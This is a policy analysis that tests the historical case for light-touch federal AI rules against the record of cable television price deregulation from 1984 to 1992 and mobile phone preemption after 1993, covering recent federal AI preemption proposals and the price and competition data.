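# What light-touch federal rules for telecommunications and the internet produced, and what that says about AI

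## The case for a minimal federal AI framework and how to test it

A light-touch framework is a federal regime that removes or withholds most binding rules on an industry and relies on competition, general law and voluntary standards. From 1984 onward, Congress and federal regulators applied versions of it to cable television, mobile phones, radio, the commercial internet and, intermittently, broadband. President Donald Trump and allies in Congress now want one for artificial intelligence (AI). They base much of their case on history, arguing that the federal government left the internet alone and deregulated telecommunications, and that growth followed.

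Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, says that President Bill Clinton endorsed a light touch for the internet in the 1990s and Congress went along, while Europe chose heavy rules and approval in advance. American leadership of the internet was "the direct result of those decisions", Cruz said in May 2025, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. In later remarks, which appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he added that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger.

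Adam Thierer (2025), a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* that bipartisan decisions in the 1990s let digital technology be "born free". A 2024 R Street essay, *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution*, reports that the US digital economy produced $2.6 trillion in value added in 2022, about a tenth of US output, and that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American. The essay credits both to the policy that the Clinton administration set out in its 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce. Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, called for "sensible, light-touch regulation" in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published ten days after the November midterm elections. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*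 (2026), by White House economists, lists deregulation among the foundations of American "AI dominance".

### What the White House and Congress have proposed

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. Its stated goal is a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of fifty state ones (Federal Register, 2025). An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, so Trump acted through federal agencies. The Justice Department had to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list would lose access to part of their federal broadband money. In *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Holland & Knight lawyers Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) noted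 that the task force was set up on time in January but that Commerce had missed its March deadline for the list.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), four pages of nonbinding recommendations dated March 20, calls on Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States should not regulate the development of AI, burden its use for activities that would be lawful without it, or penalize developers for what third parties do with their models. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning power over data centers, and control of their own use of AI. Congress would add some duties to protect minors but would otherwise rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards, without creating a new federal rulemaking body. "Undue burden" has no established meaning in this branch of law, as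 the law and policy site Just Security pointed out, so the phrase may cause trouble in court.

The nearest thing to a bill was a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4. For three years it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but left alone laws on their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The overridden laws would have included frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. These requirements went well beyond what the White House had asked for. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a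 successor, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. On November 19 Trahan announced a rewrite that would keep stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House hoped for a national law by the end of 2026, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Sets Sights on National AI Legislation by 2027*, but none has passed so far. California's frontier safety law has been in force since January, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US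 Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), short of the two-thirds needed to override a Trump veto. The bills with momentum would go beyond a minimal framework. *The strongest AI bills yet*, from the AI policy publication Transformer (2026), describes three: Trahan's revised act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

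### Four claims

The argument from history combines four claims, about growth, competition, uniformity and safety. Any one of them could be true even if the others are false.

The growth claim is that light federal rules bring more investment and growth than heavier rules would have. Cruz and Thierer state it as cause and effect, as did the R Street Institute, whose comments on the administration's AI action plan said American digital leadership "happened because" policymakers chose pro-growth rules thirty years ago. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner offers a mechanism. No regulator in the 1990s foresaw online retail on today's scale or the small businesses that depend on it, so early rules could easily have blocked uses nobody had yet thought of. The White House economists compare private AI investment from 2013 to 2024, which came to more than $470 billion in the United States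 and roughly $50 billion in the whole European Union. These totals don't show how much of the gap is due to regulation.

A companion chapter, the White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026), estimates the cost of regulation in general. One of its estimates counts every dollar of regulatory cost as a loss because it assumes that the rules yield no market benefits. The chapter acknowledges in a footnote that this assumption is "surely violated in practice", but adds that the estimate also leaves out productivity gains from deregulation. Applying the growth claim to AI raises the same problem, since it is easier to count a rule's costs than the accidents it prevented.

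Supporters rely on the competition claim more often than they state it. The claim's first step is that rivals enter when government steps back, and the second is that those rivals hold down prices and keep quality up. The R Street essay says "analog era" regulation constrained competition and choice, and that state and local communications rules often did the same. According to Notice & Comment's *The Economics of Regulatory Reform*, a summary of the White House chapter, the president's economists argue that federal regulation limits competition and raises consumer prices. Both are arguments for the first step. The second needs separate evidence, because a market can be open to any firm and still end up with two or three.

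Under the uniformity claim, one national rule beats a patchwork of state rules. Trump's order rests on it, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, put it in terms of small firms: "50 different states running in 50 different directions" would be hard on startups, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025). Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) warns of "50 competing regimes". The worry is not only Republican. Thierer's testimony quotes three Democratic governors who share it, among them Ned Lamont of Connecticut. (Lamont signed a broad state AI law in 2026 anyway, over the industry's request for a veto.)

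The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It is also easy, both here and in the historical cases, to confuse the benefits of uniform rules with the benefits of lighter ones. A strict federal law would be as uniform as a lax one. If firms save money after Congress displaces state rules, some of the saving comes from following a single set of rules and some from facing fewer requirements, and only the former supports the uniformity claim.

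The safety claim is that existing law and market incentives will secure safety without a new regulator. The White House recommendations rely on this claim for most harms to adults. Thierer argues that every state already has consumer-protection, discrimination and data-security laws that apply to AI, and cites the Massachusetts attorney general's office in support, though his testimony leaves room for new federal transparency or liability rules. Kristian Stout, a contributor to Truth on the Market, praised the White House approach as "focused on harms rather than speculative risks". The early internet is an awkward precedent for the safety claim. Tom Marlow, of the security company Dark Wolf Solutions, recalled in GovCIO Media & Research's *White House AI Framework Revives Early Internet Governance Debates* that the first internet and software releases were not secure, and that people recognized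 the exposure only later.

### The legal terms and the measure of consolidation

Preemption means that federal law displaces state or local law on the same matter. A federal rule can be a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. If Congress required AI companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, a state could demand a report within 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, attacked the June draft as a ceiling. Trahan's November rewrite would turn the bill into a floor.

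Congress can also forbid state rules without writing any of its own, but it does not typically do so, according to the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) review of the history of preemption in emerging technology. Congress has usually preempted state law to keep a national industry from fragmenting, to stop one state from setting the rules for everyone, and to draw on federal expertise. For each historical case, it therefore matters which federal rules remained after the state rules were displaced.

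In communications, those rules come mostly from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of telephone, broadcasting, cable and wireless. Trump's order also gives the agency a role in AI by directing its chairman to open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The strongest duties the FCC enforces fall on common carriers, which are firms required by law to serve any customer on just and non-discriminatory terms. Title II of the Communications Act sets out those duties for communications companies. Much of the fighting over light-touch policy has been about which companies count as common carriers and which of those duties the FCC will waive for them.

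Consolidation is a fall in the number of independent firms, usually through mergers. Economists track it with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in percent. Five firms with 20% each give 5 × 20² = 2,000. If two of them merge, the shares become 40, 20, 20 and 20, and the index rises to 1,600 + 1,200 = 2,800. A monopoly scores 10,000. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission treated anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The threshold had been 2,500 since 2010, so a market scoring between the two could be reclassified as highly concentrated without any merger.

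How well the index measures competition depends on how the market is defined. If ten cable companies each have a tenth of the country's subscribers, the national index is 1,000, which looks competitive. But if each company is the only one in its territory, the index in every territory is 10,000.

### Why growth after deregulation proves little

Cruz's comparison of America and Europe shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of regulation. He names two drivers of the American lead, technology and "the shale revolution", and the second has nothing to do with internet policy. The White House economists attribute Europe's lag to structural factors, including slower productivity growth and a less favorable business environment. Regulation may be part of that, but the two continents also differ in many other ways.

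The same economists write that many of the productivity gains of the 1990s came from technology investments of the 1970s and 1980s. If so, part of the boom that supporters credit to Clinton-era policy came from investments made before Clinton took office. Legislators also tend to lift rules when a new technology has begun to make those rules look obsolete. Cheaper equipment can then lead to both the deregulation and the growth, so the growth would follow the law even if the law had no effect.

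Thierer lists the Telecommunications Act of 1996 among the precedents for a national AI framework. That act opened local telephone markets, but it also required incumbents (established companies, often former legal monopolies) to lease parts of their networks to rivals, a requirement known as unbundling. Any growth that followed therefore took place under a mixture of lighter and heavier rules.

A better test needs a comparison group, and the standard method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a federal law cancels price controls in the ten states that have them. After the law, investment per customer rises from $100 to $150 in those states and from $100 to $140 in the other forty. A simple before-and-after comparison in the ten states would attribute the whole $50 increase to deregulation. But investment also rose by $40 in the states where the law changed nothing, so a better estimate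 of its effect is $10, the difference between the two increases.

The method assumes that, without the law, investment would have changed by the same amount in both groups. That assumption fails if the ten states were already growing faster, or if companies moved money from the forty to the ten. The method also needs an unaffected group, and national rules often leave none. Researchers then have to compare the industry with a related industry, a foreign country or a forecast, and the answer depends heavily on which one they choose. Some of the cases allow a fair comparison between states, but for others the best available evidence is a trend line whose meaning is open to argument.

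### What to look for in each case

The record includes eight cases: cable television after 1984, mobile phones after 1993, local telephone service and radio after 1996, online platforms after 1997, broadband since 2002, emergency calling, and the security of phone networks. The main evidence for the growth claim is capital expenditure, the money firms spend on long-lived assets such as cables, towers and data centers. Companies report it regularly, so the totals are fairly reliable, although trade groups compile many of them and choose the starting year.

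Competition, consolidation and reliability also matter in every case. Competition here means whether new firms entered and what happened to the prices and quality customers got. Consolidation has to be measured separately, because two large companies can compete hard for the same customers, while a hundred local monopolies don't compete with each other at all. Reliability means whether the service works, including during storms, and the evidence is outage reports where a regulator collected them.

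Safety investment is the hardest of the four to observe. It is spending on measures such as backup power, emergency calling, network security and content safety, which prevent harm that the firm would not fully bear. If a phone network fails for a night, the harm to a caller who cannot reach an ambulance may far exceed the company's lost revenue, and the company's budget need not reflect that harm. Firms seldom publish such spending, so the usual substitutes are failures that came to light and what investigators then found missing. A company can therefore underspend for years before anything shows up in the record.

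## Cable television after federal law ended local price control, 1984–1992

Cable is the oldest of the eight cases and one of the few with a comparison group. When federal law freed most cable prices at the end of 1986, roughly a third of the country's systems were already free of price control. Prices on those systems give some idea of what would have happened without the law.

### How cities licensed cable companies

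A cable company needed the city's permission to run its wires along public streets. The city granted permission through a franchise, a local license that typically lasted 15 to 20 years. Under the usual bargain, according to Crawford (2014) in *Cable Regulation in the Internet Era*, the company promised a construction timetable, a share of its revenue, some channels for community use and limits on its prices, and in return the city gave it an exclusive right to build.

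Cable price control was cruder than price control in other regulated industries. Utility regulators commonly calculated a company's costs and allowed it a set return. The economist Thomas Hazlett notes in *Rate Regulation and the Quality of Cable Television* that city councils mostly voted yes or no on a proposed increase, without much inquiry into costs. The General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, reported in its *National Survey of Cable Television Rates and Services* (1989) that cities also valued the power to delay an increase because it helped them hold cable companies to other promises, such as serving every neighborhood.

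FCC rules let cities control the price of only the basic package, which carried local broadcast stations, so premium channels such as HBO were always free of price control. A few states, including New Jersey and Connecticut, regulated prices themselves, while California and Massachusetts had started to lift controls before Congress acted. The industry complained that each locality imposed its own rules and obligations, an early version of the patchwork argument.

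### What the 1984 Act removed and what it kept

The Cable Communications Policy Act of 1984 grew out of negotiations between the National League of Cities and the cable industry's trade association. It barred cities from controlling basic prices wherever a cable system faced "effective competition" and required the FCC to define the term. The FCC defined it as the availability of three broadcast channels through an ordinary antenna. About 97% of systems met that definition. They could raise prices by 5% a year in 1985 and 1986, and control of their prices ended on December 29, 1986. By October 1988, only 3% of systems, with less than 1% of subscribers, still had regulated prices.

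Congress overrode local price rules and, for nearly every system, did not replace them with federal ones. Cities could still award franchises, set standards for construction and customer service, and collect a fee, which the Act raised from 3% to as much as 5% of revenue.

Other parts of the Act protected existing cable companies. A city that refused to renew a franchise now bore the burden of proof and could not base its refusal on the company's prices or choice of channels. Hazlett writes that this made it "virtually impossible" for an operator to lose its license. The Act also banned telephone companies, which already had wires in the same streets, from offering cable in their own territories. Congress therefore restricted entry fairly heavily even as it deregulated prices. Hazlett supports the price deregulation, but in a later essay for the Cato Institute he criticized the licensing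 provisions as bad for consumers.

### Prices and channels after 1986

City officials and the industry gave Congress very different figures for what happened after price control ended, so a House subcommittee asked GAO to collect its own. GAO drew a random sample of 1,950 systems, stratified by size, from a list of 8,126, and got 1,451 usable responses. Participation was voluntary, and the response rate ranged from 62% among the smallest systems to 93% among the largest, so the figures for small towns are the least reliable.

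Between December 1986 and October 1988, the average monthly price of the lowest-priced basic service rose 29%, from $11.23 to $14.48. The most popular basic service rose 26%, from $11.70 to $14.77. Overall consumer prices rose about 6%. The most popular package also grew from about 27 channels to 32, so its price per channel rose only slightly, from 44 to 46 cents. Premium channels became slightly cheaper. HBO, for example, fell from $10.46 to $10.31. Total revenue per subscriber, which includes premium channels and extras, rose 14%, about half as much as basic prices.

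Cable prices kept rising. GAO's *1991 Survey of Cable Television Rates and Services* (1991) reached 98% of the systems that had answered a 1990 survey. Between November 1986 and April 1991, the price of the lowest-priced service rose 56% (32% after inflation) and that of the most popular service rose 61% (about 36% after inflation). The most popular package had also grown to 35 channels, and Hazlett calculates that its real price per channel rose only about 5% over the whole period.

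Spending on programs is a better guide to quality than the number of channels, because a channel count gives a home-shopping channel the same weight as a sports network. Cable operators' spending on basic programming also rose, from $8.12 per subscriber in 1983 to $35.14 in 1992, according to industry data that Hazlett cites. Neither Hazlett nor GAO measured reliability, such as how often the picture failed or how fast a technician came.

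### How much of the increase did deregulation cause?

In December 1986, about 63% of cable systems were still under price control and 34% were not. Hazlett uses the systems without price control as the comparison group in a simple difference-in-differences analysis.

The monthly price of the most popular service rose 27.4% in the newly deregulated systems, from $11.58 to $14.76, and 23.8% in the systems that were already deregulated, from $12.03 to $14.90. The gap of 3.6 percentage points, or 31 cents a month, is the estimated effect of ending price control. If that estimate is right, local councils had hardly been holding prices down, and something else caused most of the increase that upset subscribers.

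GAO's tables give sampling errors of 1.9 points for the newly deregulated group and 3.5 for the other, so the gap between them can be tested for statistical significance. Hazlett wrote that such a test was impossible because GAO had published no standard deviations. If the two errors are independent, the margin of error on the gap is √(1.9² + 3.5²), or about 4 points, so the true gap could be anything from roughly zero to 7.6 points. Zero looks less likely when the sample is split by size, because prices rose faster in the newly deregulated systems in all five of GAO's size classes, by 1 to 11 points.

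The gap also depends on which service is compared. For the lowest-priced service, which cities had regulated, it was 6 points by October 1988. In June 1990 GAO's *Follow-up National Survey of Cable Television Rates and Services* extended the comparison to December 1989, by which time prices in the formerly regulated systems had risen 15 points more than in the others.

| Service and period | Newly deregulated | Already deregulated | Gap |
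|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular, December 1986 to October 1988 | 27.4% | 23.8% | 3.6 points |
| Lowest-priced, December 1986 to October 1988 | 31% | 25% | 6 points |
| Lowest-priced, November 1986 to December 1989 | 47% | 32% | 15 points |

Hazlett discounts the 15-point figure because some operators offered a minimal package that almost nobody bought, and its price could distort the average. This distortion probably explains only a little of the gap, because in December 1989 more than 80% of systems sold a single basic package, and the average prices of the lowest-priced and most popular services were 38 cents apart.

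The already deregulated systems may also not be a fair control. The newly deregulated ones had been free to raise prices by 5% a year for two years before GAO's starting date, so the surveys missed some of the effect. The Act also affected both groups, by giving every operator a safer license and protection from the telephone company, and by preventing towns that had chosen not to regulate prices from starting. The comparison leaves out any effect those changes had on prices everywhere. These problems would make the measured gap too small. The gap could also be too large, because the newly deregulated systems may have been adding more channels, and GAO did not publish channel counts for the two groups separately.

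Hazlett also cites subscriber numbers. A monopolist that charges more for the same package should lose customers, yet the share of homes within reach of cable that subscribed rose from 55.5% to 57.1%. Hazlett infers that the package had improved enough to justify its price. But this before-and-after comparison has no control group, and the increase itself is uncertain. In the same survey, the number of homes within reach of cable grew by 16% and subscriptions by 15%, which would leave the share about the same. The two percentages come from partly different sets of systems, because fewer could supply figures for 1986. Most of the increase in the share was in systems with more than 50,000 subscribers.

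California offers a better test of the same idea. A 1979 state law let any cable system opt out of local price control by paying 50 cents per subscriber a year into a fund for community programming. Only about a quarter of systems did so between 1980 and 1985, which suggests that most didn't find the controls very costly. Hazlett estimates that prices rose about 10% more in the systems that opted out than in those that didn't, while the share of homes subscribing did not fall relative to the others. As Hazlett acknowledges, the systems that opted out were probably the ones with the most to gain, so 10% may be too high for a typical system.

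Other economists tried to separate the effects of quality and market power directly. *Market Power and Price Increases for Basic Cable Service Since Deregulation* (Rubinovitz, 1993) compared cable systems in 1984 and 1990 and estimated how prices would have changed if quality and costs had stayed the same. It found a real increase of 18%, or 43% of the total real increase, and attributed this to companies making more use of their market power. *Cable TV*, by Crandall and Furchtgott-Roth, concluded that viewers nonetheless gained far more than they lost because service expanded so quickly. It estimated that a household in 1992 would have needed $5.47 a month in compensation to go back to the choices of 1983. That estimate covers all the changes in those years, including improvements that would have happened under price control too.

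These findings are compatible. Viewers got a larger and more expensive package that they wanted, and companies with little competition also took the chance to charge more for it. Estimates of the share of the price increase due to deregulation, or to the market power it let companies use, range from an eighth to two-fifths.

### One cable company per town

The small gap in Hazlett's comparison does not show whether cable was competitive, because both groups consisted mostly of local monopolies. John Ols, the GAO official in charge of the survey, told Congress in August 1989 that "with no competition, no limited regulation, I believe we have a monopoly," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Urged to Revive Regulation of Cable TV Industry*. The industry answered that subscribers were getting much more for their money than three years earlier.

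Investors seem to have thought that the three-channel test overstated competition in smaller markets. *Market Power of Local Cable Television Franchises* (Jaffe and Kanter, 1990) compared the sale prices of cable systems before and after deregulation, since a system's price should reflect the profits its buyer expects. Prices rose substantially outside the 100 largest television markets but showed no clear change within them, where broadcast television was a stronger rival.

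GAO's first survey found that 34% of cable systems had changed hands since the end of 1986, and its second found that 53% had since 1985. The average sale price nearly doubled, from $1,008 per subscriber in 1985 to $2,003 in 1988. Hazlett attributes part of the increase to falling interest rates. GAO did not report who the buyers were, so these figures don't show whether the sales consolidated the industry. But by 1993 one company, Tele-Communications, Inc. (TCI), served nearly a fifth of the country's cable subscribers. That year the FCC adopted a cap of 30% of subscribers for any one operator, which a federal court rejected in 2001 and again in 2009. The share of subscribers served by the eight largest pay-television companies, by then including satellite operators, rose from 69% in 1997 to 84% in 2010.

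National shares mattered less to a household than whether a second company had wires in its street, and few streets had one. GAO's *Issues Related to Competition and Subscriber Rates in the Cable Television Industry* (2003) found wired competition in about 2% of markets, where prices were about 15%, or $5 a month, lower than in similar markets without it. In a matched comparison the next year, GAO (2004) found prices 15 to 41% lower in five of six places where a new company had built a network. Crawford's review reports a range of 8 to 34% across earlier studies. New companies choose where to build, so none of these figures is a clean estimate of how a rival would affect prices in a typical town. But they all show lower prices with competition, and most are larger than the 3.6 points attributed to the end of price control in Hazlett's comparison.

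Satellite television, which was available to almost everyone by 2001, did much less to lower cable prices. GAO estimated that where satellite's share of households was 10% higher, the monthly cable bill was about 15 cents lower. Cable companies responded to satellite mainly by adding channels.

### Price control returns

In June 1991 the FCC tried to prevent new legislation by tightening its test for effective competition, which exempted a cable system from price control. It raised the requirement from three broadcast channels to six, or an established competing pay-television service. GAO calculated that systems with 80% of the country's subscribers would have stayed exempt on the six-channel test alone. Congress passed the Cable Television Consumer Protection and Competition Act in October 1992, over President George H. W. Bush's veto. Broadcasters, who competed with cable for viewers,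 lobbied hard for it. The Act banned exclusive franchises and restored price control for both the basic package and the larger "expanded basic" one, except where a system faced effective competition. Broadcast channels no longer counted as competition, and a rival had to be available to half the households in the area and serve 15% of them.

To decide what a competitive price would be, the FCC compared 377 cable systems. Those that met the law's definition of competition charged about 10% less per channel, so from September 1993 the FCC ordered price cuts of up to 10%. But the definition also covered any system that fewer than 30% of homes subscribed to, even if it had no rival. Such systems made up more than half of the "competitive" group, and they charged more than the ordinary monopolies. Systems with an actual private rival charged about 22% less. In February 1994 the FCC raised the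 maximum cut to 17%.

Operators adjusted their packages to fit the rules. The FCC could cap the price of a package, but under the First Amendment it could not tell companies which channels to put in it. Some operators had started early, while Congress was debating bills that would have regulated only the cheapest basic package. The share of systems selling two or more basic packages rose from 17% to 41% between the end of 1989 and April 1991. In Hollywood, California, a cable company raised the price of its broadcast package from $2.10 to $9.85 in April 1993, just as a price freeze took effect. It also cut its standard package from $19.90 to $13.50 and the remote control from $2.10 to 75 cents, so the total for a customer who took all three stayed at $24.10.

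Other operators moved popular channels out of the regulated packages and sold them separately, or filled the packages with home-shopping channels, which paid the cable company to carry them. The public-affairs network C-SPAN lost all or part of its slot in about a million homes. In a memo that reached the Washington Post, a TCI vice president advised the company's managers to charge more for service calls and other items the rules didn't cover, adding that "we can blame it on reregulation and the government now."

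The effect on bills is unclear. In the government's consumer price index, cable prices fell at an annual rate of 2.3% between May 1993 and November 1994 while prices of other everyday goods rose. But the trade association's yearly averages, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Cable Television*, show the price of expanded basic service rising from $19.08 in 1992 to $19.39 in 1993 and $21.62 in 1994. The FCC found that bills had gone up for nearly a third of subscribers. *The impact of the 1992 Cable Act on household demand and welfare* (Crawford, 2000) estimated that, after the companies responded to the rules, price cuts of 10 to 17% on paper were worth at most 3 cents a month to the average subscriber. A later study by Crawford and Matthew Shum was more favorable to regulation, finding that viewers got more quality per dollar in places that had signed up to regulate basic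 service, possibly because the 1992 Act required companies to offer a simple basic package.

The FCC began to loosen price control in November 1994 by letting companies charge up to $1.50 a month more if they added channels. It then let individual companies raise prices in return for investment. Time Warner, for example, could add $1 a month each year for five years in return for spending $4 billion on its network. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 ended price control on expanded basic service from March 31, 1999. Cities may still regulate the price of the smallest package where a system has no effective competition. The 1996 Act also let telephone companies into the cable business, though they made little headway for a decade.

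The average price of expanded basic cable rose from $28.92 in 1999 to $36.59 in 2003. GAO attributed the increase mainly to the cost of programs, especially sports, and to new networks that could also carry broadband internet. Between late 1994 and the end of 2005, cable and satellite prices rose about twice as fast as those of everyday goods. Verizon and AT&T began selling television over their own lines in 2006. From then until 2012, cable and satellite prices rose slightly more slowly than those of everyday goods, but Crawford knew of no study that had measured how much of the change was due to the new competition.

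## Mobile phone service after states lost power over prices and entry, 1993 onward

Mobile phone service is the strongest evidence supporters of light-touch rules have. The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1993 barred states from regulating mobile prices or the entry of new companies, and it let the FCC auction licenses to new competitors. The 1984 cable law, by contrast, had freed cable companies' prices while keeping telephone companies out of the cable business. In the nine years after the 1993 act, the average price of a mobile minute fell 79% and the number of subscribers grew almost ninefold.

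### What Congress took from the states

When Congress acted, two companies sold mobile service in each area. The FCC had at first intended to license only one, on the assumption that mobile service was a natural monopoly. It divided the country into 734 license areas and gave out most of the licenses by lottery between 1984 and 1989. Hazlett (2003), in *Is Federal Preemption Efficient in Cellular Phone Regulation*, describes the resulting service as reasonable but expensive and badly fragmented, with little fall in prices since it began. (Hazlett was also a senior adviser to a firm that had consulted for Verizon Wireless.)

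The 1993 act rewrote section 332 of the Communications Act. From August 10, 1994, state and local governments could not regulate mobile companies' prices or market entry. States kept power over "other terms and conditions", a phrase with uncertain limits. The FCC (2000) held that state courts could generally still award damages against mobile companies. By 2003, California, Maryland and several other states were considering rules on contracts, trial periods and service quality.

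Mobile companies also remained common carriers under federal law, although the FCC (1994) excused them from several of the usual duties, such as filing their prices with the agency. Congress told the FCC to review competition in the industry every year, and the first review was the *Annual Report and Analysis of Competitive Market Conditions* (1995).

A state could ask to keep price control if competition was not protecting its residents from unreasonable prices. Eight states did, according to RCR Wireless' *Carriers Oppose State Oversight of California's Cellular Industry*. California's regulators asked for about 18 more months of control, even though they reported that mobile prices in the state were among the highest in the country and had not fallen with costs. New York's regulators admitted that they regulated lightly but argued that the threat of stricter control held prices down. Both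 states expected new competitors to eventually make control unnecessary, and wanted to protect customers until then.

The FCC rejected seven of the petitions in May 1995 (Gregson 1995, *FCC Rules Local Public Utilities Can't Regulate Wireless Charges*), and no state kept its power over prices. Two years later the California Public Utilities Commission (1997) accepted that it could no longer even hear complaints that a mobile price was unreasonable.

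### Prices in regulated and unregulated states

In January 1993, 23 states regulated mobile prices in some way and 29 did not, counting the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico as states. Hazlett summarizes two studies that compared prices with and without state regulation. William Shew examined prices in 95 markets in 1985, 1988 and 1991, adjusting for local incomes and population. Prices were typically higher where states regulated them, but the difference was not statistically significant in two of the three years. Tomaso Duso studied prices from 1984 to 1988 in 122 markets and also found them slightly higher under regulation, though most of the differences were not statistically significant.

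Hazlett suggests how price control could have raised prices. Companies had to file planned price changes publicly, often in advance, so each of the two could see the other's cut coming and match it. Companies that needed permission to raise prices also had reason to start high and avoid later cuts. But high prices may instead have led states to regulate, and Duso found that costs were slightly higher in the regulated markets. The two studies are good evidence that state control did not make service cheap, but weaker evidence that it made service expensive.

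Hazlett also compares the share of people with mobile phones in the ten largest markets, four of which were in regulated states. In March 1990 the share was 2.0% in the regulated markets and 3.0% in the others. By September 1996, two years after state control ended, the regulated markets had fallen further behind, at 9.6% compared with 19.3%. By the end of 2001 they had almost caught up, at 47% compared with 49.5%. Hazlett reads the catch-up as a sign that federal preemption worked, but the timing better fits the arrival of new competitors, and some of the regulated markets had started late. Hazlett also notes that New York's subscriber figures appear to contain errors.

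### How the FCC brought in new competitors

Mobile companies need spectrum, the range of radio frequencies that carries their calls, and only the federal government could supply it. The FCC set aside 120 megahertz (MHz) for six new licenses in each area, more than double the 50 MHz that the two existing companies shared. It began auctioning spectrum in 1994, sold the first large licenses for the new phone networks in 1995, and sold the rest in 1996 and 1997. The largest licenses covered much bigger territories than earlier licenses had, and companies could bid on many at once. Sprint assembled nearly nationwide coverage this way. After the FCC waived its usual restrictions, Nextel built another national network from thousands of licenses intended for dispatching taxis and pizza deliveries.

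Without limits on the auction, the existing companies might have won the new spectrum, since they had the most to lose from competition. The FCC prevented this by capping each company at 45 MHz of spectrum in a market. An existing mobile company already held 25 MHz, so buying one of the new 30 MHz licenses in its own territory would have taken it to 55 MHz. The FCC raised the cap to 55 MHz in 2001 and abolished it in January 2003.

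However, many winners of one group of 30 MHz licenses went bankrupt. In July 2003, more than 80% of that group, measured by the population the licenses covered, was still unused.

The FCC also dealt with interconnection, the duty to carry calls between networks. A new mobile company has little to sell unless its few thousand customers can call everyone else, and the local telephone company could have refused to connect them or charged heavily for it. Number portability, which lets customers keep their number when they switch companies, came much later. The FCC ordered it in 1996 but delayed it until November 2003.

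### What brought prices down

The industry's trade association surveyed its members on revenue, minutes and subscribers. Hazlett divides the reported revenue by the reported minutes to get a price per minute. Dividing revenue by year-end subscribers gives a rough monthly bill.

| Year | Subscribers (millions) | Price per minute | Minutes per subscriber per month | Monthly revenue per subscriber |
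|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 7.6 | $0.51 | 123 | $63 |
| 1993 | 16.0 | $0.57 | 100 | $57 |
| 1995 | 33.8 | $0.51 | 93 | $47 |
| 1997 | 55.3 | $0.44 | 95 | $41 |
| 1999 | 86.0 | $0.27 | 143 | $39 |
| 2002 | 140.8 | $0.12 | 366 | $45 |

The 79% fall in the price per minute overstates how much customers saved, although they did get far more service for less money. The average bill fell only about 20% between 1993 and 2002, while the average customer talked for nearly four times as long. Companies had begun to sell large monthly allowances of minutes at a flat price, and customers used them.

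The price of a minute fell by 45 cents, but only 6 cents of that drop came by 1995, before the new networks opened. The end of state price control could have accounted for at most those 6 cents on its own, and Hazlett acknowledges that companies may have been cutting prices to prepare for new competitors, as FCC reports suggested. More than half of the jurisdictions had no price control to remove. Still, the states had wrongly warned that customers would suffer without price control. Prices fell, and use grew faster than before.

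Most of the decline came after the new companies opened, which points to the auctions and the spectrum cap as causes. Their effects are hard to separate because the auctions supplied the licenses and the cap made sure that many went to newcomers. Number portability cannot explain any of the fall before 2003. New technology explains some of it, because digital networks carried more calls over the same spectrum and phones became cheaper to make. But two companies with little competition could have kept more of those savings as profit.

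The ban on state entry regulation may have mattered more than the ban on price control, though nobody tested its effect in the same way. A company building a national network did not have to persuade fifty state commissions that each state needed another phone company. States that allowed entry could also have distorted competition by regulating newcomers and established companies differently. This is a good argument for a uniform rule, and the strongest part of the case for light-touch regulation of mobile service.

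Hazlett goes further and argues that the patchwork of local networks was itself a major problem, which mergers solved. Customers wanted to use their phones while traveling, and national networks could offer one price across the country. In engineering tests, the share of dropped calls fell from 1.66% in 2001 to 0.87% in 2002, although this is weak evidence of how towers fared in a storm, which depends partly on backup power. But the FCC had created much of the patchwork by dividing the country into 734 areas. National pricing came from joining those areas as well as from limiting state rules.

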